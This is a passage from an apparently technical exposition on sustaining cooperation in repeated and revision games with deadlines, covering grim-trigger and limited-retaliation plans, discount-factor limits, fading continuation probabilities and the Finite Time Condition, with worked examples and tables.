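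This calculation allows for only one defection, and on that basis the smoother schedule would do just as well, since it leaves 28 to come from round 12 onward. But a player could defect in round 12, sit through the retaliation in round 13, cooperate in round 14 and defect again in round 15, for a total of 10 + 3 + 7 + 10 = 30. That is more than the smoother schedule leaves, but less than the 32 left by the uneven one.

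Limited retaliation makes the payment scheme harder to finance. With these payoffs, the scheme needs a game of at least two rounds under permanent punishment and at least six under limited retaliation. In both cases, someone must hold the savings and refuse to pay a defector. The players therefore need a court or a trusted third party to enforce the payments, though no longer to enforce cooperation itself.

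In one of Milchtaich and Weiss's models, cooperation makes players gradually less selfish, so that each puts more weight on the group's average payoff and less on their own. Suppose that, in the running example, the weight on a player's own payoff starts at 1 and falls by 10% after every round of mutual cooperation. By round 7 it is 0.53. A lone defector then values the outcome at 0.53 × 13 + 0.47 × 6.5, or about 9.95, which is slightly less than the 10 from cooperating. If the game lasts at least seven rounds and the players do not discount future payoffs, they can cooperate to the end, because nobody wants to defect in the last round and a defection in any earlier round would end the cooperation for good. In a six-round game they cannot, because a lone defector in the last round would still value the outcome at about 10.3.

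## Games with a deadline and random chances to revise

Backward induction starts from a round that the players know is the last. If chances to act arrive at random, the players may know when the game ends without knowing which chance is their last. Kamada and Kandori (2020), in *Revision Games*, showed that this uncertainty can be enough to sustain cooperation, even though the players receive only one payoff.

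In a revision game, two players prepare actions before a deadline. At random moments, both get a chance to revise. Each sees what the other has prepared, and they choose new actions at the same time. Only the actions in place at the deadline determine the payoffs. Kamada and Kandori apply the model to the period before a stock exchange opens, when traders can still change their orders, and to election campaigns in which candidates restate their policies.

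### Revising without a deadline

A version without a deadline shows how revision games resemble repeated games. In *Cooperation in Revision Games and Some Applications*, Kamada and Kandori (2019) describe two samurai who guard a village. Bandits will attack once, with probability p each night until they do. Every night, each samurai defends the gate or hides, and each can see what the other does. When the bandits come, each samurai gets 2 if both defend and 0 if both hide. If only one hides, he gets 3 and the other gets −1.

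The samurai are in the same position as players of an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with continuation probability 1−p. If δ measures only their patience, their overall discount factor is δ(1−p). Hiding raises a samurai's payoff by 1, and retaliation lowers it by 2 per night, so grim trigger sustains cooperation if δ(1−p) ≥ 1/3, and one night of retaliation is enough if δ(1−p) ≥ 1/2.

As the deadline approaches, the probability of another chance to revise falls to zero, and the threat of retaliation weakens with it.

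### Grim trigger before a deadline

Suppose chances to revise arrive independently of one another at an average rate of λ per unit of time. With time t left, the probability that no further chance arrives is e^(−λt). The time s left at the last chance has probability density λe^(−λs), because a chance must arrive at that moment, at rate λ, and no other can follow, which has probability e^(−λs).

The example for the rest of this section is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players choose how much to cooperate. Each chooses an action between 0 and 1, and player i gets 2aⱼ − aᵢ², twice the other's action minus the square of their own. The Nash action is 0, since a player's own action only costs them. Full cooperation gives each player 1. If both players choose a, the deviation gain and the retaliation loss are

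G(a) = a² and L(a) = 2a − a².

A plan x(t) fixes the action that players should choose if a chance arrives when t is left. Under grim trigger, they follow the plan until someone departs from it and then choose the Nash action at every later chance. A deviation at t brings its gain only if no further chance arrives. If one does arrive, the players' last revision is to the Nash action instead of the planned one. So the plan is an equilibrium if, at every t,

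G(x(t)) e^(−λt) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ L(x(s)) λe^(−λs) ds.

At the deadline the right-hand side is zero, so the planned action must slide to the Nash action. The best plan is as cooperative as the condition allows, which means that both sides are equal until the plan reaches full cooperation. Differentiating both sides with respect to t gives

dx/dt = λ(G(x) + L(x))/G′(x).

In the example, G + L and G′ both equal 2x, so dx/dt = λ and the best plan is x(t) = λt, up to a maximum of 1. The players cooperate fully until the time left falls to 1/λ. After that, the later their chance to revise comes, the less they cooperate. If chances arrive once a minute on average, players who get one 30 seconds before the deadline choose 0.5.

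The expected payoff can be calculated from t* = 1/λ, the moment when the players stop cooperating fully. With probability e^(−λt*), no further chance to revise arrives, and each player gets L(1) = 1 more than the Nash payoff. The later revisions are together worth the right-hand side of the condition, which equals G(1)e^(−λt*) at t*. The total is (1 + 1)/e = 2/e, or about 74% of the payoff from full cooperation. Kamada and Kandori obtain this share for every game with a linear benefit and a quadratic cost, whatever the size of the cost.

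The share does not depend on λ either, provided that the game lasts at least 1/λ. Making the game longer than that does not bring more cooperation. *Essays in Revision Games* (Kamada, 2012) explains that changing the arrival rate is equivalent to changing the unit of time. If chances arrive twice as often, the players keep cooperating fully until half as much time is left, so the average number of chances during the slide stays the same.

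It matters much more how quickly benefits appear when players cooperate a little. Kamada also considers a benefit of aⱼᵐ, where the exponent m lies between 0 and 2, with the same quadratic form of cost. The calculation above then gives a share of

(2/(2−m)) e^(−m/(2−m)).

This is 96% for m = 1/2, 74% for m = 1 and 20% for m = 3/2. When the exponent is low, even a little cooperation is valuable, so players still have a lot to lose shortly before the deadline, when they can resist only small temptations.

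In the earlier Cournot example, each firm produces 1.25 under full collusion and 5/3 in the Nash equilibrium. The best plan keeps output at 1.25 until the time left is about 1.09/λ, then raises it towards 5/3. On average, the firms earn 97% of the full collusive profit and 71% of the extra profit that full collusion would add to the Nash profit. Kamada illustrates the result with two fishing boats that watch each other closely and must return when the fish market opens at six. A school of fish passes every ten minutes on average. The boats catch the collusive amount early, then let every school pass until the last eleven minutes, when they add to their catch if another school comes.

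These results assume that everyone knows the deadline. *Characterizing Agent Behavior in Revision Games with Uncertain Deadline* (2022) studies games that may end at an earlier or a later date, and concludes that the uncertainty makes players less cooperative. Its equation for the plan mistakenly weights punishments before the earlier date as if the game always ran to the later one, but the conclusion still holds when this is corrected. If the two dates are equally likely and 1/(2λ) apart, the planned action in the example falls to about 0.31 just before the earlier date, compared with 0.5 if the later date were certain. If the game continues, the plan jumps back to 0.5 and then gradually falls to 0. However, another of the paper's findings, that uncertain players also adjust their actions more slowly, does not hold after the correction. Before the earlier date, the plan in this example changes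 at the rate λ, as it does with a fixed deadline.

### Retaliating for a share of the remaining time

Under the strategy of Hao and colleagues, a deviation with time t remaining triggers retaliation for a time qt, after which the players return to the plan. Because the retaliation lasts only a share of the remaining time, it always leaves time for that return. Retaliation of fixed length would be less suitable because, shortly before the deadline, it would last through the end of the game, just as grim trigger does.

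The equilibrium condition differs from that for grim trigger only in the period that the loss covers. Suppose a player deviates once with time t left and everyone obeys afterwards. There are three possibilities for the last chance to revise after the deviation.

- No further chance arrives. The deviator keeps the gain G(x(t)). This has probability e^(−λt).
- The last chance arrives during the retaliation, when some s between (1−q)t and t is left. Both players choose the Nash action, and the deviator loses L(x(s)).
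- The last chance arrives after the retaliation. Both players choose the planned action, as they would have done without the deviation, so nothing is gained or lost.

The deviation therefore does not pay if

G(x(t)) e^(−λt) ≤ ∫ L(x(s)) λe^(−λs) ds, with s running from (1−q)t to t.

This condition must hold at every t from T, when the players choose their first actions, down to the deadline. With q = 1, it becomes the condition for grim trigger.

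### Cutting the time into slots

Hao and colleagues look for plans that hold the action constant for a while and then step down. They divide a game of length T into slots, each taking up a fraction q of the time left when it starts. Slot n therefore starts when (1−q)ⁿ⁻¹T is left and ends when (1−q)ⁿT is left. If the game lasts 10 minutes and q is 0.4, the first slot runs from 10 minutes before the deadline to 6, the second from 6 to 3.6, and the third from 3.6 to 2.16.

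The slots have this shape because retaliation for a deviation in one slot always ends in the next. A deviation at the start of slot n is punished exactly until the slot ends, and a deviation at the end is punished throughout slot n+1. So the condition for slot n involves only the actions aₙ and aₙ₊₁.

At the end of slot n, the whole retaliation falls in slot n+1. Let τ be the length of that slot, q(1−q)ⁿT. The integral is then L(aₙ₊₁) times the probability that the last chance arrives in slot n+1. Dividing both sides by the probability that no further chance arrives gives

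G(aₙ) ≤ L(aₙ₊₁)(e^(λτ) − 1).

This recurrence links each action to the next. It covers only the last moment of the slot, so we also need to check the earlier ones. If u is the time left until slot n ends, and t is again the time left until the deadline, the condition divided by e^(−λt) is

G(aₙ) ≤ L(aₙ)(e^(λu) − 1) + L(aₙ₊₁)(e^(λqt) − e^(λu)).

The left-hand side is constant throughout the slot. The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to t is

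λe^(λu)(L(aₙ) − L(aₙ₊₁)) + λq e^(λqt) L(aₙ₊₁).

If the plan steps down, L falls from one slot to the next, so neither term is negative. Deterrence is therefore hardest at the end of the slot, when the least time is left, so a plan that satisfies the recurrence there satisfies the condition throughout the slot.

In later formulas, including those for the best plan, Hao and colleagues mistakenly use the length of slot n instead of that of slot n+1. Slot n is longer by a factor of 1/(1−q), so these formulas overstate the deterrent. With q = 0.4, they allow actions close to the deadline that are about two thirds too high, and players would deviate from them.

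### The problem of the last slot

The recurrence determines how high an action can be once the next one is known, so working backwards requires a final action to start from. The best grim-trigger plan ends at the Nash action, but a limited-retaliation plan that ends there must use the Nash action in every slot. With that ending, nobody loses anything from retaliation in the last slot. The right-hand side of the recurrence is then zero, so the second-to-last action must have no deviation gain and must be the Nash action too. The same argument applies to each earlier slot, back to the first.

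The cause is the combination of a stepwise plan and Nash play throughout the final slot. At the end of the last cooperative slot, a player can gain a fixed amount by deviating and has only Nash play ahead. Under a continuous plan, that gain can shrink to zero as the final stretch of Nash play approaches. Kamada finds grim-trigger plans that prescribe the Nash action throughout a final stretch and still sustain cooperation earlier. In the example, players could choose 0 throughout the last minute and λ(t−1) before it, capped at full cooperation. This plan is an equilibrium, but a worse one than x(t) = λt.

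So the final action in a step plan must be above the Nash action. Hao and colleagues choose one, a_c, by applying the condition at the start of slot c, the last slot but one. The retaliation then covers exactly that slot, and the condition becomes

G(a_c) ≤ L(a_c)(e^(λτ) − 1),

where τ is now the length of slot c itself. In the example this means that a_c can be at most 2(1 − e^(−λτ)).

However, cooperation is easiest to sustain at the start of a slot. At the end of slot c, the retaliation falls entirely in the stretch that follows, which this condition does not cover. Players also cannot sustain any positive action all the way to the deadline. Suppose they plan to choose 0.1 until the end, with q = 0.4 and an average of one chance a minute to revise. The condition is then 0.1 ≤ 2(1 − e^(−0.4t)), which fails when less than about eight seconds are left. A player who gets a chance in those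 last seconds gains by choosing 0.

Hao and colleagues respond by accepting an approximate equilibrium in the last stretch, where a player can gain at most a small amount ε by deviating. Just before the deadline a deviator risks almost nothing, so ε must be about as large as G(a_c), which is 0.01 for an action of 0.1. They also suggest using the grim-trigger plan in the final stretch. Retaliation that ends early can't sustain as much cooperation as that plan requires, so the plan works only if players stop forgiving deviations there.

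### A plan without a last slot

Neither remedy is necessary in the example. Since the slots shrink in proportion to the time left, infinitely many of them fit before the deadline, and the plan can keep stepping down without ever reaching a last slot. The following derivation shows that the plan

aₙ = min(1, λq(1−q)ⁿ⁺¹T)

satisfies the recurrence in every slot.

The planned action is the smaller of (1−q)z and 1 in slot n, and the smaller of (1−q)²z and 1 in slot n+1, where z = λτ = λq(1−q)ⁿT.

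If (1−q)²z is at most 1, then aₙ₊₁ = (1−q)²z. For any action a between 0 and 1, L(a) = a(2−a) is at least a, and e^z − 1 is at least z. The right-hand side of the recurrence is therefore at least (1−q)²z × z = ((1−q)z)², which is at least the deviation gain, aₙ².

If (1−q)²z is above 1, both actions, the gain and the loss all equal 1. The recurrence then requires only that e^z − 1 ≥ 1, which holds because z is above 1 and e − 1 is about 1.72.

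So every slot passes the check exactly, with no gain from deviating tolerated. The plan does not unravel because it never prescribes the Nash action before the deadline. It needs no starting point because we can propose the whole plan at once and check each slot, instead of calculating it backwards.

The next table applies the plan to the ten-minute game with q = 0.4 and one chance a minute. The gain and loss are the two sides of the recurrence. The last column shows the most cooperative step plan that satisfies the recurrence in these slots.

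| Slot | Minutes left | Simple plan | Gain | Loss | Most cooperative step plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 9.84 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 to 3.6 | 0.864 | 0.746 | 2.47 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.6 to 2.16 | 0.518 | 0.269 | 0.721 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.16 to 1.30 | 0.311 | 0.097 | 0.230 | 0.649 |
| 5 | 1.30 to 0.78 | 0.187 | 0.035 | 0.077 | 0.384 |
| 6 | 0.78 to 0.47 | 0.112 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.228 |

The simple plan is more cautious than necessary. Close to the deadline the loss is about twice the gain, so players could cooperate about twice as much. Doubling every action there would multiply the gain by four and the loss by about two, making them equal.

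Working backwards and choosing the largest action the recurrence allows in each slot, up to 1, gives the most cooperative step plan. Hao and colleagues prove that, among plans built on these slots, one that never steps up and never exceeds full cooperation gives the highest expected payoff. The calculation needs a starting action, but the choice hardly matters if it starts far enough down the sequence. In the example, each action is the square root of an expression roughly proportional to the next action, so errors shrink quickly. If the starting action is 50% too high, the one before it is about 22% too high and the one before that about 11%.

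On average, the simple plan gives each player 30% of the payoff from full cooperation, and the most cooperative step plan gives 49%.

### The price of forgiveness

The step plan falls short of grim trigger's 74% partly because it limits the action throughout each slot to a level that is safe at the slot's last moment. A continuous plan can use the extra deterrence available earlier in the slot.

The best continuous plan has a simple form close to the deadline. There the exponential terms are close to 1, and L(x) = 2x − x² is close to 2x. Suppose that the plan is x(t) = βλt for some number β. The deviation gain is then β²λ²t². The expected loss is approximately the integral of 2βλs × λ from (1−q)t to t, which is

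βλ²t²(1 − (1−q)²) = βλ²t² × q(2−q).

The gain does not exceed the loss if β is at most q(2−q). Near the deadline, the best plan is therefore approximately λq(2−q)t, compared with λt under grim trigger. With q = 0.4, players who get a chance to revise just before the deadline can cooperate only 64% as much as under grim trigger.

The approximation is less accurate farther from the deadline, so the plan has to be calculated numerically. The table gives the results for several retaliation fractions, including the three that Hao and colleagues use in their simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma (0.33, 0.6 and 0.85). The third column gives the time left, in units of 1/λ, when full cooperation ends.

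| Retaliation fraction q | Slope near the deadline | Full cooperation ends | Expected payoff, share of full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.55λ | 2.15 | 58% |
| 0.4 | 0.64λ | 1.80 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.75λ | 1.48 | 66% |
| 0.6 | 0.84λ | 1.27 | 69% |
| 0.85 | 0.98λ | 1.04 | 73% |
| 1 (grim trigger) | λ | 1.00 | 74% |

If the players give up the last 15% of the retaliation, they lose about one percentage point of the expected payoff, and if they give up half of it, they lose about seven. The end of the retaliation is the least valuable part because the plan becomes less cooperative as the deadline approaches, and a player then loses less by switching to the Nash action.

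In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, sufficiently patient players can shorten the retaliation without giving up any cooperation. In a revision game, shortening it always reduces cooperation, because once the best plan drops below full cooperation, it uses all of the available deterrence. Grim trigger is therefore the better strategy if nobody makes mistakes, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge. Their case for forgiveness depends on players making mistakes.

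### Deviations during the retaliation

The condition covers departures from the plan, but subgame perfection also requires players to be willing to retaliate. Hao and colleagues leave this question aside, partly because they consider securing cooperation more important than securing retaliation. The question is easy to settle for their strategy.

As with a fixed number of punishment rounds, the retaliation ends at a set time whatever the players do, and the Nash action is the best reply to itself. Both players replace their actions at the next chance, so disobeying affects a payoff only if no further chance arrives. In that case, a player in the example who chooses a instead of 0 gets −a² instead of 0, so disobeying never raises the player's payoff, for any q or λ.

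A history in which a retaliation has ended needs no separate check, because play continues as if nobody had deviated. This argument and the equilibrium condition together cover every history.

They cover only single deviations, but the number of chances to deviate has no upper limit. The proof in *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* removes deviations one at a time, starting from the last moment at which a strategy differs from the prescribed one. With random chances there may be no such moment, for example if a player intends to deviate at every chance. The argument used earlier for repeated games, where discounting made late deviations negligible, can be adapted to this case. The probability of more than N chances shrinks to zero as N grows, and payoffs in the example lie between −1 and 2, so deviations after the Nth chance are negligible for a large enough N. The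 single-deviation test is therefore sufficient, and the plan without a last slot is an exact subgame perfect equilibrium.

A program for this strategy has to record whether each player obeyed at the most recent chance to revise, because comparing the standing actions with the current plan is not enough. In the ten-minute game, a player following the simple plan might choose 0.864 with four minutes left and get no further chance for two minutes. By then the plan has dropped to 0.311, though the player has done nothing wrong. The algorithm that Hao and colleagues published compares the standing actions with the current plan at every moment, so it would retaliate against players who had no chance to revise.

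## Cases in which only non-cooperation can be sustained

In some games, no retaliation can sustain cooperation, however long or severe it is. A designer can check for this first by comparing a player's gain from deviating with the largest loss that any later punishment could impose.

### Too little patience

In the running example, grim trigger sustains steady mutual cooperation only if δ is at least 1/4. No other punishment can sustain it at a lower δ, because an offender who keeps defecting gets at least 1 in every later round, and under grim trigger they get no more than 1.

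Grim trigger's threshold applies only to plans in which both players cooperate in every round, so other forms of cooperation can be possible below it. Players who take turns exploiting each other, as described earlier, need a δ of only 1/12. The following proof shows that below 1/12, players who don't randomise can't sustain any form of cooperation.

Take any round of an equilibrium, and let v₁ and v₂ be the players' average payoffs per round from the next round on. Both are at least 1, because either player can always defect. Suppose first that both are supposed to cooperate in this round. Each gets 10 by obeying, or 13 by defecting and then at least 1 per round, so each needs

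vᵢ ≥ 1 + 3(1−δ)/δ.

The two players together need v₁ + v₂ ≥ 2 + 6(1−δ)/δ. But no outcome of the stage game gives them more than 20 in total, so 6(1−δ)/δ can be at most 18, which requires δ ≥ 1/4. If δ < 1/4, the players can't both cooperate in even one round.

Without mutual cooperation, the players' payoffs in a round sum to at most 13. Suppose one player is meant to cooperate while the other defects. The cooperator gets 0 instead of 1, and so needs an average payoff of at least 1 + (1−δ)/δ = 1/δ in later rounds. The other player's later average is at least 1. The two averages therefore sum to at least 1 + 1/δ. Since this sum can be at most 13, δ must be at least 1/12. Below 1/12, only mutual defection can be sustained.

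Randomising does not lower this limit. *On Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Sorin, 1986) proved the corresponding result for a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 5, 0 and 1, and the same argument applies here. If player 1 cooperates with probability s and player 2 with probability t, player 1 would gain s(1 + 2t) on average by defecting for certain, and player 2 would gain t(1 + 2s), for a joint gain of s + t + 4st. The players' expected total payoff in that round exceeds the 2 from mutual defection by 11(s + t) − 4st, which is at most eleven times the joint gain.

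In equilibrium, the joint gain can't exceed the present value of the later surpluses, since permanent defection is the worst that can follow. If E is the highest expected surplus in any round, that present value is at most Eδ/(1−δ), and therefore

E ≤ 11Eδ/(1−δ).

When δ is below 1/12, the factor 11δ/(1−δ) is less than 1, so E must be zero.

When δ is between 1/12 and 1/4, players who randomise may both cooperate in the same round. At δ = 0.15, for example, each can cooperate in the first round with probability about 0.21, so both do about one time in 23. If exactly one cooperates, they take turns exploiting each other from then on, starting with the one who cooperated. Otherwise they defect forever. The prospect of exploiting first makes each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting in the first round.

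Sorin also gives the limit for other payoffs. It is the smaller of the gain from defecting against a cooperator and the gain from defecting against a defector, divided by the difference between a lone defector's payoff and the Nash payoff. In the running example this is 1/12. With the payoffs of 5, 6, 0 and 1 from the MIT notes, both gains are 1 and the limit is 1/5. This equals grim trigger's threshold, so no strategy can sustain cooperation below that threshold in that game.

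Passing this test does not mean that a particular plan will work. Stahl (1991), in *The graph of prisoners' dilemma supergame payoffs*, studies how the possible payoffs depend on the discount factor. Mailath, Obara and Sekiguchi (2000), in *The Maximum Efficient Equilibrium Payoff in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, identify a critical discount factor above which players can sustain every efficient payoff combination that gives each at least the minimax payoff. Below such levels, as Sorin points out, a payoff combination may be possible at one discount factor and impossible at a higher one.

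### A future that fades

So far the chance of another round has been constant. If it declines over time, as it might for two firms in a dying industry, cooperation may be impossible even though the game has no last round and the players start out very patient.

Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example in which the discount factor starts near 1 and falls towards 1/2 without reaching it. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets −3. Cooperation then requires a discount factor of at least 3/5. The discount factor eventually falls below 3/5 and stays there, and from then on only defection can be sustained. By backward induction, the players therefore defect from the first round, however slow the decline. If a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, cooperation requires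 a discount factor of only 1/2, which the discount factor always exceeds. The players can then sustain any feasible payoffs above the minimax if the decline is slow enough.

Some patterns of decline in continuation probabilities rule out cooperation whatever the payoffs. In *The effect of punishment duration of trigger strategies and quasifinite continuation probabilities*, Jones (1999) calls continuation probabilities quasifinite if permanent defection is the only subgame perfect equilibrium in every Prisoner's Dilemma. The simplest case is a game with a known last round, after which the continuation probability drops to zero, but Jones (1995) notes in *The Classification of Continuation Probabilities* that the class is broader.

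To see which patterns belong to the class, let pₜ be the probability that round t + 1 follows round t, and suppose that the players do not otherwise discount. In each round t, a public lottery selects mutual cooperation with probability xₜ, the level of cooperation, and mutual defection otherwise. Before the draw, each player must decide whether to obey the lottery, and the other player sees this decision.

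A player who refuses to obey gains G whenever the lottery calls for cooperation, which is Gxₜ on average. If the retaliation lasts one round, the player loses Lxₜ₊₁ on average in the next round, provided that there is one. Refusing does not pay if Gxₜ ≤ Lpₜxₜ₊₁, or

xₜ₊₁ ≥ Gxₜ/(Lpₜ).

In the running example, G/L is 1/3, so the condition is xₜ₊₁ ≥ xₜ/(3pₜ). When pₜ is below 1/3, any cooperation in this round requires more in the next, to make up for the lower chance that the next round takes place. If pₜ stays below 1/6 from some round on, any positive level of cooperation must more than double every round. Even a level of 1% would then exceed 100% within seven rounds, which is impossible, so the level must be zero in all of those rounds. The condition then requires a level of zero in the round before them, and so on back to the first round.

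Other payoffs change only the ratio G/L. Whatever that ratio is, if pₜ falls to zero, it eventually stays below G/(2L), and the same argument applies. Therefore, with a one-round retaliation, only defection can be sustained in any Prisoner's Dilemma whose continuation probabilities fall to zero.

### The spectral test

A longer retaliation adds terms to the loss. With k rounds, the condition is

Gxₜ ≤ L(pₜxₜ₊₁ + pₜpₜ₊₁xₜ₊₂ + …), with k terms on the right.

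Jones collects the conditions for all rounds into one matrix inequality. For a one-round retaliation, the inequality is (G/L)x ≤ Px, where x is the list of all the levels and P is the matrix with the continuation probabilities just above its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. For a k-round retaliation, P + P² + … + Pᵏ replaces P.

Whether cooperation is possible depends on the spectral radius of this matrix, which measures how fast a list of numbers can grow under repeated multiplication by the matrix. If the spectral radius is below G/L, the inequality holds for levels between 0 and 1 only when they are all zero. Applying the inequality n times shows that (G/L)ⁿx is at most the nth power of the matrix times x, where x is the list of levels. As n grows, the right-hand side becomes negligible compared with (G/L)ⁿ, so x must be zero.

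If P has spectral radius r, the matrix for k rounds has spectral radius

r + r² + … + rᵏ.

With a constant continuation probability p, r equals p, and comparing this sum with G/L gives the usual length condition with p in place of δ. Since r is a factor of the sum for every k, no length of retaliation can sustain cooperation in any Prisoner's Dilemma when the radius r is zero. Jones uses r to define the quasifinite class. Continuation probabilities that fall to zero belong to this class because they make r zero.

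*Cones of Cooperation for Indefinitely Repeated* (Jones, 1995) shows that players can still cooperate if the continuation probability pₜ comes arbitrarily close to zero, as long as this happens infrequently. Suppose that pₜ is usually 0.9 but that a shock lowers it to 0.01 after one particular round. With a one-round retaliation in the running example, the players can cooperate fully until the last four rounds before the shock, when the level of cooperation must fall to 0.59, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.03. If the game continues after the shock, they can return to full cooperation at once.

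A worse shock requires a longer dip, so shocks that keep getting worse must come further apart each time. The long calm stretches between them keep r at 0.9. If the shocks came every ten rounds and their survival probabilities fell to zero, r would be zero and the players could never cooperate.

This exception assumes that players commit themselves before the draw. The levels that satisfy Jones's inequality form a cone, so players can multiply them all by the same factor and still satisfy it. That works only if lowering the level also lowers the temptation to defect. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with a public lottery, players see the result of the draw before they act. A player instructed to cooperate then gains 3 by defecting, however unlikely that instruction was.

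Just before the shock, players can lose at most 90 to later retaliation, which is worth only 0.9 at a survival probability of 0.01, so they defect. In the round before that, they have nothing to lose in the next round and too little to lose afterward, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If shocks this severe keep recurring, the players never cooperate. The negative results also hold in the ordinary game, because seeing the draw first can only increase the temptation to defect.

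### Deadlines and the Finite Time Condition

In a revision game, the best grim-trigger plan climbs from the Nash action at the rate λ(G + L)/G′ as the time left increases, so an increase of dx in the planned action takes up G′/(λ(G + L)) dx of time. The Finite Time Condition of Kamada and Kandori requires that the whole climb from the Nash action to full cooperation take a finite time:

∫ G′(x)/(λ(G(x) + L(x))) dx < ∞.

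If the condition holds, players can sustain some cooperation with grim trigger. Otherwise the best plan is to play the Nash action throughout, however long the game is. In the earlier example, where G is a² and L is 2a − a², the integrand is 1/λ and the climb takes 1/λ, which is the time left when full cooperation ends.

Cooperation can start only if the temptation G shrinks faster than the loss L near the Nash action, where both approach zero. Suppose instead that G is always at least some fixed fraction m of L. The integral is then at least m/(1+m) times the integral of G′/(λG), which is proportional to the change in log G. As G goes to zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the integral diverges and the climb takes infinitely long.

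Kamada proves that a difference in powers is enough, for example if G is proportional to a² near the Nash action and L is proportional to a. A smaller difference may not be enough. If L exceeds G only by a factor of |ln G|, G/L goes to zero but the integral is infinite.

A linear public good fails the condition. Two players choose how much to contribute, and each unit costs the contributor r, where 1 < r < 2, and gives each player 1. If both contribute a, then G = (r−1)a and L = (2−r)a, so G/L is the same for every a. With r = 1.5, G and L both equal a/2, and grim trigger would sustain full contributions in an infinitely repeated game if δ ≥ 1/2.

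Suppose instead that the players face a deadline and get a chance to revise once a minute on average. In the last 40 seconds, another chance is less likely than not. A player who withholds the largest contribution planned for this period gains half of it if no further chance arrives, and loses at most the same amount if one does. Since the gain is more likely, the player withholds any positive amount, so nobody contributes in the last 40 seconds. The same argument then applies to the 40 seconds before, and so on back to the start. It also applies when the players contribute unequal amounts, because adding up their gains and losses gives the same comparison.

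For the same reason, sellers of identical goods who compete on price cannot sustain cooperation. The gain from undercutting and the loss from a price war are practically equal at every shared price, not only at the monopoly price.

This changes as soon as the goods differ. Kamada and Kandori place two shops at the ends of a street along which buyers live. A buyer values the good at v, and travelling the whole street costs c, so c/v measures how different the two offers are. The Nash price is c. If both shops charge a price p slightly above c, the best deviation is a small cut that attracts only some of the rival's buyers. The cut gains (p−c)²/(8c), while retaliation costs (p−c)/2, so the gain shrinks faster than the loss as p approaches c. The next table gives the expected profit under the best grim-trigger plan when the game is long enough.

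| c/v | Share of full collusive profit | Share of the extra profit from collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 42.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.2 | 64.1% | 53.9% |
| 0.3 | 79.7% | 68.6% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 88.9% |

In an infinitely repeated game, by contrast, sufficiently patient sellers can collude even if their goods are identical.

All these results are for grim trigger, but limited retaliation with the Nash action can't sustain a plan that grim trigger can't. Limited retaliation punishes for only part of the time left, and as long as the plan never gives a player less than the Nash payoff, a shorter punishment can't increase the expected loss from deviating. Harsher punishments don't help in the public good game or the game with identical goods, because the Nash payoff in both is already the minimax payoff.

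### Ways to pass or fail near the deadline

A designer whose game fails the Finite Time Condition may be able to change the payoffs near the Nash action, for example by making the first units of cooperation very valuable. If each player's payoff is the square root of the other's contribution minus their own contribution, then G is a and L is √a − a. Each unit contributed still lowers the contributor's payoff by a constant amount, as in the linear public good, but Kamada shows that the plan x(t) = λ²t²/4 works until it reaches full cooperation.

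Another possibility is to make the first units free. Kamada considers a game in discrete rounds, where a chance to revise arrives with probability p in each round. Every unit that a player gives is worth 2 to the other and costs the giver 1, except that the first ε units cost nothing. If ε is zero, players never cooperate. If it is positive, giving 0 and giving ε are both Nash equilibria, so the players can promise ε at the deadline and threaten 0. With t rounds left, this lets them sustain

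x(t) = ε((1+p)/(1−p))ᵗ.

For ε = 0.01 and p = 0.1, the planned gift reaches 1 when 23 rounds are left.

Other details of the game can also prevent cooperation. Kamada shows that if players have a finite number of actions and one is strictly dominant, they always choose it. In the running example, defecting gains a player at least 1 if no further chance arrives, and any later punishment lowers that player's payoff by at most 12. Chances arrive once a minute on average, so another chance in the last four seconds is unlikely enough that both players defect. The same reasoning then applies to the four seconds before that, and so on back to the start.

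A delay in responding has the same effect, even if players can choose from a continuous range. If they can never react to anything from the last second, nobody can punish a deviation in the final second, so players defect then, and by the same reasoning in the second before it, and so on backwards. Kamada doubts that this counts heavily against the theory, since some cooperation would return if players were willing to give away a tiny amount.

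### Small steps in a fading future

Choosing from a continuous range of actions can also rescue cooperation when the continuation probability falls to zero. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, found the exact condition for an important class of games. As Benoît and Krishna present it, players can sustain something better than the Nash action if and only if the sum

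2⁻¹ ln p₁ + 2⁻² ln p₂ + 2⁻³ ln p₃ + …

is finite. The result requires smooth payoffs and best replies, and a Nash equilibrium that is inefficient and satisfies a regularity condition.

The powers of 2 come from the way the temptation shrinks. Take the payoffs from the revision-game example, in which the gain from deviating is a² and the loss, 2a − a², is at least a. With a one-round retaliation, a plan a₁, a₂, … therefore works if

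aₜ² ≤ pₜaₜ₊₁.

Taking logarithms gives 2 ln aₜ ≤ ln pₜ + ln aₜ₊₁. Since no action exceeds 1, dividing by 2ᵗ⁺¹ and summing over the rounds shows that ln a₁ is at most the sum above. If the sum is finite, the players can choose a first action small enough to meet this limit and then set each later action aₜ₊₁ to aₜ²/pₜ. If the sum is minus infinity, the first action must be zero. Using the exact loss instead of this lower bound changes the limit on a₁ by a constant factor, but not whether the sum is finite.

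For example, if the continuation probability falls to a tenth of its previous value every round, the sum is 2 ln 0.1, so the first action can be 0.01. The table shows the first rounds of this plan.

| Round | Chance of another round | Planned action | Gain from deviating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000002 |

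Cutting the action to a tenth cuts the gain from defecting to a hundredth, but it cuts the loss of the next round's cooperation only to a tenth. Cooperation can therefore still be sustained if the continuation probability also falls to a tenth. With Jones's lottery, the gain and the loss shrink in the same proportion, so smaller steps bring no such advantage.

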